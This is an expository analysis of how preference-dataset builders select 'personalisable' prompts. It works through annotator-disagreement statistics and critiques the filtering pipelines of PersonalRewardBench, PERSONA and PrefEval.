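Ryan and colleagues require both the prompt and the responses to be personalisable, so they would drop even the good pair on "glibbermood". A builder who cared only about what each choice reveals could keep it, since the user's taste for jokes is real whatever their reason for asking. Judging prompts first still has a practical advantage, because a chatbot can do it before writing any responses. Ryan and colleagues suggest that chat services could use this check to decide when to show a user two responses and ask which they prefer.

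### Content and presentation

Ryan and colleagues distinguish the content of a response from its presentation, which is how that content is expressed. Content personalisation adapts to the user's knowledge, opinions and values, and includes recommendations. Presentation personalisation covers style, personality, formatting and length.

A single choice rarely shows which of the two mattered. Suppose that a user's reward for a response is the sum of a content score, c, and a presentation score, p. The chance of choosing response A over response B is then

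logistic[(c_A − c_B) + (p_A − p_B)].

Suppose A is a short answer in favour of vegetarianism and B is a long answer against it. Maya agrees with A but slightly prefers long answers, so her content difference is 2 and her presentation difference is −0.5. Leo slightly disagrees with A but loves short answers, so his differences are −0.5 and 2. Both totals are 1.5, so each user has an 82% chance of choosing A. If the next two answers make the same argument at different lengths, the content difference is zero, so Maya's chance of choosing the short answer falls to 38% and Leo's rises to 88%.

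Pairs that vary only one thing are therefore easier to interpret, and a builder who generates responses can try to produce them. *PersonaFactory* (2026) does something similar by giving a model instructions that set the formality, structure, density, warmth and other stylistic features of each reply, while requiring it to keep every fact, step and number that the answer needs. A user's request for a particular length or format overrides the style.

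Models do not always keep style and content separate when told to. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) compared answers written for a reader with a high-school education and one with a PhD. Telling the model to adapt its style made the answers differ more, as intended, but also increased bias linked to the reader's identity. The paper's own method starts from an answer written without reference to the reader, changes only its presentation and then checks the content. Dataset builders who want pairs that differ only in style may need a similar check.

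The distinction also helps resolve an apparent conflict over plain explanations. Ryan and colleagues count them as personalisable. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses requests such as "What does a price-to-earnings ratio measure?" to identify models that personalise when they should not. In one example, a model explained gross domestic product correctly, then told a retired police officer that the figure measures an economy much as crime statistics measure a city's safety. In another, a model explained a balance sheet, then suggested that the user, a new parent who was losing sleep, contact her college's counselling service.

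The two groups are asking different things. Wang and colleagues chose questions that a model can answer fully without knowing anything about the user. Two users can still want different answers to such a question, because one prefers a single sentence and the other a worked example. A chatbot could learn these preferences from their past choices without mentioning their jobs or sleep. Adapting to preferences and using personal details can overlap, though, since a comparison from the user's own work can be a good way to explain something. The LLM judge that gave a lower score for the remark about counselling also wrote that a simple personal example can help.

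A labeller that looks hard enough can find a way for almost any fact about a user to affect almost any answer. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* describes a small model that labelled a user's creativity as relevant to a basic factual question because the answer could draw a link to creative processes. After training on human judgments, the model labelled the trait as irrelevant because it should not change a basic definition. In the same study, human annotators marked about 20% of user attributes as relevant to a given prompt, while the language models marked 40 to 60%. The instructions were lenient enough to count any effect on the response, so the gap suggests that models overestimate how often there is a reason to personalise. A labeller that applies Ryan and colleagues' test could make the same mistake by reading the word "potentially" too broadly.

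### Personalisable prompts are mostly not controversial

A prompt is controversial if people take opposing public positions on it, as they do on euthanasia. The reasonable-disagreement test covers far more prompts, including ones on uncontroversial subjects. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' *Diverging Preferences*, annotators disagreed about two responses to a request to describe the hot pots of two Chinese cities, Chongqing and Chengdu. One response compared them feature by feature in a numbered list, while the other put each city under its own heading. Annotators also disagreed about two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", and about whether an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should discuss interpretations of quantum mechanics.

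A filter that kept only prompts on controversial topics would discard all these pairs. The loss would be serious for a builder who wants to learn how users like their answers, since format alone contributed to at least a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

A controversial prompt does not always reveal a user's values. If both responses to "Should euthanasia be legal?" are balanced surveys, one short and one long, the pair passes the response test, but the choice shows only which length the user prefers. To learn where users stand, a builder needs responses that favour different positions, which brings a risk of sycophancy. The label "personalisable" covers both kinds of pair, so builders who want only one kind need a further label for whether the responses differ in content or presentation.

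### Should translation and reformatting count?

The criteria treat presentation inconsistently. Tone and depth are enough to make an explanation personalisable, but requests for reformatting and translation don't qualify, even though people have preferences about the results. The hot-pot example shows that people disagree about how to structure a list. If a user asks for instructions as a list, one response might number ten short steps and another might group the steps under three headings, and reasonable people could prefer either.

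The criteria partly resolve this for reformatting prompts by allowing an exception when the responses vary significantly in structure or add something creative beyond the request. Excluding these prompts by default is reasonable because the user has usually supplied the content and named the format, so the responses differ mainly in whether they follow instructions. If the user asks for bullet points and one model writes a paragraph, the user's choice between the responses reveals nothing about their taste.

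The criteria make no such exception for translation and class the differences between translations as trivial. That is right for many short requests, but a German translation of "Can you send me the file?" has to use either *du*, the "you" for friends, or *Sie*, the "you" for strangers and formal occasions. The wrong one can sound rude or stiff.

The differences are larger in literature. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) collected readers' comments on human and machine translations, including comments on how natural the wording was and whether its formality suited the scene. One reader disliked a sentence in which a character's "legs refuse obedience" and preferred the human version, where his legs "won't do what they're told to". Readers cared about more than accuracy, but they tended to prefer the human translations, so the study is weaker evidence that readers disagree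 with each other.

*Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025) found that individual translators have recognisable styles. Its classifiers identified which of two human translators, or a machine, had produced a literary translation, with average accuracy ranging from 77% for Japanese to 99% for Chinese. But people find this task difficult, according to the paper, so readers may not notice many of the differences that the classifiers used.

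The best argument for excluding everyday translation is that a user's choice between translations often reveals little about the user. Someone who asks for a German version of an email may not read German well enough to judge it. If they do, they may choose the formal *Sie* for an email to a client and the informal *du* the next day for one to a friend. A reward model trained to treat the first choice as a lasting preference for formality would mispredict the second.

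The blanket rule also simplifies the labeller's job, but it excludes some useful pairs. Literary translation is the clearest case for an exception. A reader comparing two translations of a poem into a language they know well uses the same kind of taste as one comparing two descriptions of a beach in Hemingway's style, which the criteria admit.

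## How often people disagree in preference data, and why

Ryan and colleagues' criteria rely on a guess about what other people would choose. In some datasets, several annotators judge every pair, so researchers can count how often people disagree and look for the reasons. These counts can mislead, because a handful of annotators may agree on a pair that would divide a larger group, and an annotator's mistake looks the same as a difference in taste.

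### The chance that two people differ

Suppose that a share p of a population prefers response A and everyone else prefers B. If a researcher picks two people at random, the first prefers A and the second prefers B with probability p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the chance that the two people differ is

2p(1 − p).

| Share who prefer A | Chance that two people differ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
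| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% |

A population with a 70/30 split therefore produces nearly as many disagreements as an evenly divided one.

Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, call this probability "contention". They divide it by its largest possible value so that it ranges from 0 to 1. With two options, the largest value is one half, so the formula becomes 4p(1 − p).

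Their version also allows for people who take no side. Two people conflict only if both hold a view, so indifference lowers contention. In the 2016 American presidential election, contention over the two main candidates was 0.89 among people who voted for either one. It fell to 0.31 when the researchers included the estimated 41% of eligible voters who did not vote.

Letting annotators mark a tie can lower the measured rate of disagreement. If 20% of annotators mark a tie and the rest split evenly, the chance that two randomly chosen annotators pick opposite responses is 2 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 32%. It would be 50% if no one marked a tie and annotators still split evenly. Two datasets can therefore have different measured rates of disagreement only because they treat ties differently.

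### What a few annotators miss or invent

Even careful dataset builders seldom pay for more than four or five opinions per pair, so they can miss disagreement. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A and four random annotators judge the pair. All four choose A with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, and all four choose B with probability 0.3⁴, or 1%. About a quarter of such pairs will therefore show no disagreement. With three annotators, the figure is 37%.

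Annotators' mistakes can look like disagreement even when everyone has the same preference. Suppose that everyone prefers response A, but each of four annotators independently marks the wrong response 5% of the time. All four mark A with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so about 19% of the pairs show at least one dissent.

| Votes of four annotators | Real 70/30 split, no errors | No real disagreement, 5% error rate |
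|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 25% | 81% |
| Three against one | 49% | 17% |
| Two against two | 26% | 1% |

An even split is much better evidence of real disagreement than a single dissenter. In a hypothetical dataset where half the pairs are truly contested and half are not, 95% of the pairs that split two against two would be contested, compared with 74% of those with one dissenter. Of the unanimous pairs, 23% would also be contested, and a builder who kept only visible disagreements would lose them.

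The average disagreement over a whole dataset is more reliable than the label on any one pair. Four annotators give six comparisons between two people. The two people differ in three of these comparisons when the vote is three to one, and in four when it is two to two. For pairs with a 70/30 split, these votes occur with probabilities 0.487 and 0.265, so the average share of comparisons that differ is 0.487 × 3/6 + 0.265 × 4/6, or 42%, which is exactly 2p(1 − p) with p = 0.7. A large dataset with few annotators per pair can therefore be used to measure how contentious its pairs are on average, but many individual pairs will be mislabeled, and only more opinions on the same pair can correct that.

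### Telling error from taste

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or other mistakes, and signal when it comes from annotators' own beliefs and experience. One round of votes is not enough to tell them apart. If 5% of the votes are for B, 5% of people may prefer B, or everyone may prefer A but mark B by mistake 5% of the time.

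Researchers can separate them by asking the same person twice. Someone with a settled preference should repeat their choice, while a random slip should seldom recur. If each judgment has a probability e of being a slip, a person contradicts themselves with probability 2e(1 − e). Two different people give different answers with probability

2e(1 − e) + 2p(1 − p)(1 − 2e)².

The first term is the disagreement that errors alone would cause, and the second is the disagreement that differences in taste add. With a 5% error rate, a person who judges the same pair twice contradicts themselves 9.5% of the time, and two people with the same taste disagree equally often. If the population is split 70/30, two people disagree 43.5% of the time, and differences in taste account for the extra 34 percentage points.

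*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of how consistently people repeat their own preferences. Participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences.

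Under the simple model above, 68% self-agreement implies that each judgment has a 20% chance of being a slip. That estimate is too high if some participants merely moved to "about the same", and ten people are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Still, 20% is far above the 5% in the earlier example.

Agreement between different people is often no higher than people's agreement with themselves in the repeat test. *DMoERM* (2024) puts agreement between people at 60 to 75% for earlier preference datasets, and *TaP* (2025) measured nearly 80% on 300 samples. But the repeat test used pairs that the researchers had selected for substantial differences in the use of personal memories, whereas ordinary datasets contain many pairs in which nearly everyone rejects a plainly worse response. The figures therefore don't show that people agree with strangers as often as with themselves.

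Comparing annotation formats is fairer when the same people judge the same pairs in each format. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computing course, judge 720 pairs both by choosing between the responses and by rating each response separately from 1 to 5. Two people judged each pair.

When choosing between responses, the two annotators picked the same option 59% of the time, and one person's choice matched their own ratings 60% of the time. The difference is clearer on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Kappa was 0.50 within a person and 0.40 between people. The change of format between rating and choosing probably caused some of the self-contradiction, so the study does not isolate mistakes as asking the same question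 twice would.

Only about a quarter of the pairs that strongly divided the annotators in one of the two formats did so in the other, even though the same people judged them. A builder who labels a prompt as disputed because two annotators once disagreed may get a different label by rephrasing the question they were asked.

Repeated judgments are sometimes more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again much later and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Judging similarity may be easier than choosing which response one prefers.

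### What repeated questions can and cannot show

People can contradict themselves because they have no opinion, rather than by mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for PRISM participants who had scored an identical exchange more than once. One participant had said "Hello" to a chatbot and scored its reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call such an answer, given only because someone asked, a non-attitude.

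Another participant scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. They call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Of 44 cases in which scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts do not show how common either type is in PRISM as a whole.

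The distinction matters to a dataset builder because the remedies differ. A reward model learns nothing about the user from a pair of greetings, so the builder can drop that pair. The two scores for the Kanye reply may reflect two things the user cares about, fairness and directness, so more pairs on similar questions could show which one the user usually puts first.

Consistent choices are imperfect evidence of an annotator's taste, because they can have other causes. An annotator who does not know that a response contains a false date will make the same choice next week. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will choose consistently, but their disagreement is partly about what the instructions mean.

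*VariErr NLI* (2024) addresses persistent errors by having annotators review their own and each other's labels and explanations. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The reviews showed that errors often look like legitimate differences of interpretation. In preference data, an annotator could similarly check whether a colleague had overlooked a false statement before treating the colleague's choice as a matter of taste.

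Repeating every judgment would double the cost of a dataset, but repeating a few can show which annotators are unreliable. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how people want robots to behave, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives less weight to participants whose answers change.

Researchers can also look for patterns across items without repeating any. If one annotator chooses the shorter response in pair after pair, those choices are probably not random slips. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that disagreement came largely from such stable tendencies, and that certain annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other.

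### Disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, contains the most detailed count of disagreement in general preference data. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose public versions had included only combined verdicts. Most of the prompts came from real requests to chatbots.

In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, marking which response they preferred, if either, and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators per pair scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

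The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

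Agreement was low in both MultiPref (weighted kappa 0.268) and HelpSteer2 (0.389). In weighted kappa, a two-step gap on the preference scale counts four times as much as a one-step gap, so annotators who differ only over "slightly" and "significantly" lower the score only a little.

The gap between 39% and 24% does not show that HelpSteer2's annotators had more similar tastes, because the two datasets were collected differently. HelpSteer2 scored responses separately, which produces a tie whenever the two scores match, and it sometimes had only three annotators, which left fewer chances for someone to disagree. Its roughly 1,000 annotators were all based in the United States, while MultiPref's 189 annotators were fluent English speakers who did not have to live there.

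These rates also don't show how much of the disagreement comes from taste rather than error. If MultiPref's annotators had shared the same preferences but each marked the wrong response 12% of the time, four annotators would still have split on 40% of pairs. This rough calculation ignores ties and the filter for slight preferences. But the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies an even higher error rate, 20%, so a dataset builder cannot rule out error as the explanation from the disagreement rates alone.

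### Why annotators disagreed

To find the reasons, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories in the same way. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The test was demanding because a pair could have several causes and the researchers had to name exactly the same set. On a measure that gives credit for partly matching sets, agreement was 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2.

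| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What was at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | How much detail to give |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Paragraphs, lists or headings |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% | Which of several valid readings to answer |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | The quality of creative writing |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | How much expertise to assume |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | Mistakes that some annotators missed or thought minor |
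| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether a request is too harmful to answer |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether a model should attempt the task |
| Refusal against compliance | 5% | 4% | Whether declining was right |
| Refusal against refusal | 20% | 0% | How to decline |

The columns add up to about 160% because many pairs have more than one cause. The samples were small, so a figure such as 38% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

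Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Format and underspecified requests were also among the most common. Direct conflicts over values were rarer. The category closest to them was safety, which accounted for 16% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. In one such pair, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there are none, and the other listed some. Annotators may have differed over the treatment of animals, or over whether a chatbot should lecture its users.

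HelpSteer2 probably lacks safety disputes because of its prompts more than its annotators. MultiPref, by contrast, takes some of its prompts from a harmlessness dataset that the AI company Anthropic released, and those prompts invite refusals. A dataset of political questions would presumably contain more disagreement over values. For ordinary requests, however, a dataset builder will mostly find disagreements about how responses are presented.

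Underspecified requests need separate treatment. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a common database program). One model described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other imitated the command line and waited for input. The user knew which kind of response they wanted, but the annotators had not written the prompt and had to guess. This kind of disagreement may largely disappear when people judge responses to their own prompts, as they do in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. A chatbot can also often resolve it by asking what the user wants, without learning the user's tastes.

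Disputes over capability can come from a similar uncertainty. When a user typed "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??", one model replied that it could not evaluate the expression and the other offered an interpretation. An annotator who read the prompt as an arithmetic problem would expect the answer 20, while one who saw only garbled text might respect the first model for admitting that it could not answer.

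Errors were a factor in up to a quarter of the disagreements. In one HelpSteer2 pair, a response to a number theory question recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a way of listing prime numbers that does not solve the problem. Annotators who don't know the mathematics could easily mistake the response for a good answer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, since over 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they inferred the causes from the texts and votes, and a visible difference in length doesn't prove that an annotator cared about it. Some pairs on which all annotators agree also differ in length. Having the annotators judge the same pairs again could have identified stable disagreements and confirmed which differences mattered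 to them.

### Different favourites and unacceptable answers

A vote for A over B does not show whether the voter would also be content with B. Suppose two users privately score two responses out of 100. The first gives A 80 and B 75, and the second gives A 75 and B 80. They will vote for different responses, but either would be content with the other's favourite. If the first user gave A 80 and B 20, and the second gave A 20 and B 80, the votes would be the same, but each would reject the other's choice. Personalisation would make a large difference in the second case but little in the first.

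Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to measure this difference in Malaysia. One of their examples is a question about the year the country became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A person might choose the answer that best fits their region's history and still think the other one acceptable.

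The researchers gathered posts and podcast transcripts from Malaysian websites and had a language model write prompts on the recurring topics, including religion, work, language and regional identity. Three language models each wrote one response to each prompt. For each prompt, three participants independently marked every response as acceptable or not acceptable and gave a short reason. They could accept all, some or none of the responses. The dataset has 963 ratings from 20 participants on 107 prompts.

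On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. Participants accepted more than one response to a prompt 70% of the time. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A dataset that recorded only the most accepted response would leave out the second response.

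Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%, and that acceptance rate alone would produce a figure close to 79%. If every rating were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, each response would have a 72% chance of being accepted by at least two of three people. The chance that at least two of the three responses would meet that threshold is about 80%. The 79% figure therefore does not by itself show that the accepted responses reflect different cultural outlooks. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that.

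Chua and colleagues also found that counting only one winner per prompt made the responses in position A appear dominant. A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. But majorities accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. How the researchers broke ties may explain part of this difference, because 44 prompts had no single most accepted response.

The sample is too small to estimate how often Malaysians would accept several answers, and the researchers don't claim to do so. But the study shows that a format that allows only one winner can hide broad acceptance of the losing answer. It also suggests an easy addition to preference datasets. After comparing two responses, annotators could also mark whether each is acceptable, which would separate mild preferences from real objections.

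Annotators may agree more often on whether a response is acceptable than on which of two responses is better. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), two annotators agreed on acceptability 84% of the time. When they chose the better of two responses, their agreement score was 72%, with half a point given when only one of them marked a tie. The two figures are not directly comparable, because agreement on acceptability can be high by chance. If two annotators each rated a random 90% of responses acceptable, they would agree about 82% of the time.

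### The same prompt in different populations

A prompt's rate of disagreement depends on who is asked, because the p in 2p(1 − p) is a share of a particular population. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with a 2024 survey of young Malaysians by the Merdeka Center, a polling organisation. It asked about the privileges that Malaysia gives to Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples). Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Two random respondents would therefore conflict 47% of the time, close to the maximum.

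Opinion was less divided within groups than across the whole sample. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, so at most 39% of random pairs would disagree. Among East Malaysian respondents, 65% favoured equal treatment, so at most 46% of pairs would disagree. If everyone takes a side, a random Malay respondent and a random East Malaysian one would disagree 57% of the time, more often than two random people from the whole country.

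How much people disagree on a question can depend on where they live. In the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, 51.9% of voters chose to leave, and Dori-Hacohen and colleagues calculate a contention of 1.00 on their scale. In Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain, they calculate a contention of 0.16. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) gives the example of gun control, which divides Americans but causes little debate in Denmark.

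Populations can also differ in expertise. In surveys that Dori-Hacohen and colleagues use, 98% of American scientists said that living things have evolved, while 31% of American adults said that living things have always existed in their present form. A prompt about evolution would split a general pool of annotators but hardly divide a pool of biologists. We can judge whether the disagreement is reasonable only from the facts, not from the size of the split.

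Opinion also changes over time. In the early 1970s, fewer than 20% of Americans wanted to legalise marijuana. Disagreement rose as support grew, peaked around 2012, when half the population supported legalisation, and then began to fall.

Even unimportant disputes can divide people. In 2015, a photograph of a dress spread online because some viewers saw it as black and blue and others as white and gold. In a poll of about 3.5 million readers, contention was 0.88, nearly the same as between the two main candidates in the 2016 election.

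The choice of annotators therefore affects which prompts are selected. Suppose 95% of people in one region prefer response A, and 95% of people in another region of equal size prefer response B. Two people from the same region would disagree only 9.5% of the time, but two people from different regions would disagree 90.5% of the time. A dataset builder who recruited annotators from only one region would see near-unanimity and probably discard the prompt, even though a user's preference would be enough to guess their region with 95% accuracy.

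## How published datasets select their prompts

Most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair of responses, so their builders cannot select prompts by counting disagreements. Some use a language model to label existing prompts. Others generate questions around a stated preference, collect more varied responses, or ask people to raise disputed subjects.

### The three filters of PersonalRewardBench

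Ryan and colleagues wrote the reasonable-disagreement test for PersonalRewardBench, a collection for comparing personalised reward models. They built the collection from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They first dropped users with fewer than five pairs, then had GPT-4o-mini apply the written criteria to the remaining conversations, and finally dropped pairs on which all five LLM judges agreed.

| What remained | Arena pairs | Arena users | PRISM pairs | PRISM users |
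|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 | 13,383 | 68,371 | 1,396 |
| After the five-pair minimum | 10,092 | 1,004 | 52,580 | 1,294 |
| After GPT-4o-mini's labels | 3,927 | 353 | 26,663 | 734 |
| After the five judges | 1,338 | 131 | 16,705 | 720 |

The minimum is necessary because a personalised reward model must be trained on some of a user's choices and tested on others. Ryan and colleagues sort each user's conversations chronologically. They train the model on the first half, use the next 20% to choose between versions of it, and test it on the last 30%. A user with five pairs therefore supplies only one or two test pairs. The minimum excludes more than 90% of Arena users but keeps 31% of the pairs, because a few people voted often.

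For PRISM, the researchers paired every two responses to the same message and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. The starting figure of 68,371 appears to count single rated responses, because PRISM can yield at most 67,227 pairs. Its 8,011 opening prompts have at most four responses each, which make six pairs, and its 19,161 later messages have two responses each, which make one. The drop from 68,371 to 52,580 therefore does not measure how many pairs the five-pair minimum removed.

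The labelling stage left 39% of the Arena pairs and 51% of the PRISM pairs. PRISM's higher share makes sense, since its participants held most of their conversations about their values or about disputed subjects. But both figures probably understate how many pairs GPT-4o-mini accepted. In PRISM, 560 of the 1,294 users disappeared, while the average number of pairs per user fell only from 41 to 36. If GPT-4o-mini had rejected half of each user's pairs, the average would have fallen to about 20, and hardly anyone would have lost all their pairs. In the Arena data, nearly two thirds of users disappeared, while the average rose from 10 pairs to 11.

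The most likely explanation is that the researchers also removed users who no longer had enough data, along with those users' pairs that had passed, though their description of the pipeline doesn't mention this step. It is therefore safer to read the 39% and 51% as what was left after this stage than as GPT-4o-mini's acceptance rates.

The five judges then removed another 66% of the Arena pairs and 37% of the PRISM pairs. Only 4% of the original Arena pairs reached the final collection.

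### Prompts that did not survive

Ryan and colleagues give the example of "What is the 145th most popular language", which was removed because its author had contributed fewer than five pairs. GPT-4o-mini would probably have rejected this factual question anyway, but the same rule must have removed many better prompts. The five-pair minimum removed 22,908 Arena pairs. If 39% of them would have passed the labelling stage, the same share as for frequent users, the minimum removed about 8,900 personalisable pairs, more than twice as many as remained after labelling. These pairs are of little use for testing a personalised model, which needs several choices from the same person, but a builder could still show the prompts to new people.

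GPT-4o-mini removed the prompt "Please sort these numbers: 6, 4, 2, 7, 5, 11, 1". Nearly everyone would want the list to run from 1 to 11, and someone who wanted the reverse would probably have said so. The criteria also reject prompts that test the model, as this one appears to.

The request for films like the video game Factorio passed GPT-4o-mini's check but was removed at the judging stage. Factorio is about building automated factories, so one person might want a documentary about industry and another a science fiction film. The prompt is much like the request for books for a software engineer, which the criteria give as an example of a good prompt. It may have been removed more because of the two responses than because of the question. If one model had listed games instead of films, all five judges would have preferred the other response. Dataset builders who can generate new responses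 should therefore not treat every removed prompt as bad.

### Choosing the demonstrations

Ryan and colleagues used DSPy, a tool that searches for prompts and examples that score well, to select the 15 demonstrations at the end of GPT-4o-mini's instructions. Demonstrations help where the written rules are ambiguous. For example, the criteria accept requests for explanations and reject factual questions, but "Why is the sky blue?" could be either. A labelled example of a similar question shows the model which rule to follow.

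The researchers had 20 labelled training examples to draw on. There are 15,504 ways to choose 15 examples from 20, even if their order makes no difference, so a search normally tries only a few. For each set of demonstrations, the program

1. adds the set to the written criteria,
2. has the labeller classify the 30 development examples, and
3. counts how many of its labels match the human ones.

It then keeps the set with the most matches.

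Ryan and colleagues give more detail about a similar search in another part of their project, where a language model predicts a user's choices. The model reasons about a random selection of the user's past pairs and predicts each choice. The program keeps the correct predictions and their reasoning as demonstrations. After ten attempts, it picks the set of demonstrations that leads to the best predictions on other pairs.

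The researchers do not say whether they chose the labeller's demonstrations in this way. If they did, the demonstrations would lean towards easy cases, because the program discards any example the model gets wrong. The numbers fit this explanation, though perhaps by coincidence. Without demonstrations, the labeller was right 77% of the time, and at that rate it would get about 15 of the 20 training examples right.

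Thirty development examples are also too few to rank sets of demonstrations reliably, since a single example changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Suppose ten sets would each lead to 80% accuracy in the long run. If their scores varied independently, the best of the ten would score about 90% on the development examples by luck alone, despite being no better than the others.

Ryan and colleagues set aside 50 other examples for the final test, but the improvement they report, from 77% to 83%, may not have been measured on those examples. The percentages match 23 and 25 correct answers out of 30, and no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives either one.

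### Asking whether a question is controversial

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) also started from PRISM, but they wanted prompts that would bring out differences in background and values. Their benchmark, *PERSONA*, has 1,586 simulated users with profiles based on American census data. They removed every opening prompt that lacked a question mark or had fewer than five words. GPT-4 then judged, zero-shot, whether each remaining question was controversial, and the researchers dropped those that would not produce diverse opinions. This left 3,868 of the 8,011 prompts (48%).

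Castricato and colleagues do not report separately how many prompts the text rules and GPT-4 removed. GPT-4 kept at least 48% of the prompts that reached it, which is the figure if the rules removed none. If the rules had removed 2,000 prompts, GPT-4 would have kept 64% of the rest.

The text rules are easy to apply but exclude some of the best prompts. Kirk and colleagues found a group of near-identical PRISM prompts asking "Does God exist?", from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. In groups like this one, people preferred different responses even though the subject was the same. The length rule removes that wording of the question because it has only three words. It would also remove "Is abortion wrong?", and the question-mark rule would remove "Write a eulogy for my grandmother".

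Asking whether a prompt is controversial also selects different prompts from asking whether reasonable people disagree about it. The controversy question excludes most matters of taste but can include "Do vaccines cause autism?", and a zero-shot labeller has no examples showing whether such a prompt should count. The two projects therefore didn't necessarily keep the same prompts, even though they kept similar shares, 48% and 51%.

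The narrower question suits PERSONA better than it would suit a general preference dataset. For each simulated user, GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer and then rewrote it to reflect the user's values. The rewriting can change the substance of an answer to a political question, but a profile listing someone's age, job and beliefs might change a recipe very little.

To test part of their system, Castricato and colleagues had 80 people play the parts of 20 of the simulated users and compared their choices with those of language models playing the same parts. GPT-4's agreement with the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa. This result supports using GPT-4 to imitate a described person, but is not evidence that GPT-4 can recognise a controversial question.

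### Building questions around a stated preference

A dataset builder can also start with a user's preference and write a question whose answers would mostly fail to take it into account. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2025) uses this method for PrefEval, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots remember what users have told them. In one example, a user says "I have a phobia of birds" and later asks for a good, interactive pet for an apartment. A chatbot may well suggest a parrot if it has forgotten the phobia.

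Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, generated about 10,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 everyday topics. The researchers combined three checks to reduce them to about 3,000:

- Human labellers removed questions that contradicted the preference, already allowed for it or lacked necessary details such as a location.
- Five language models answered the questions without seeing the preferences, and the researchers gave priority to pairs on which the models often violated the preference.
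- A language model rated how easily a chatbot could violate each preference and how much reasoning a suitable answer needed. Its prompt included 50 examples that people had rated.

The researchers then chose about 50 pairs per topic by hand, which left 1,000.

This procedure selects a question together with a preference, so the same question can pass for one user and fail for another. The question about pets passes for the user who fears birds but would probably fail for one who likes dogs, because most chatbots would suggest a dog anyway. Yet either user's choice between a response that recommends a dog and one that recommends a parrot would reveal something about that user. Using PrefEval's ratings to select prompts for a preference dataset would therefore exclude many personalisable ones, especially those where the usual answer suits most users.

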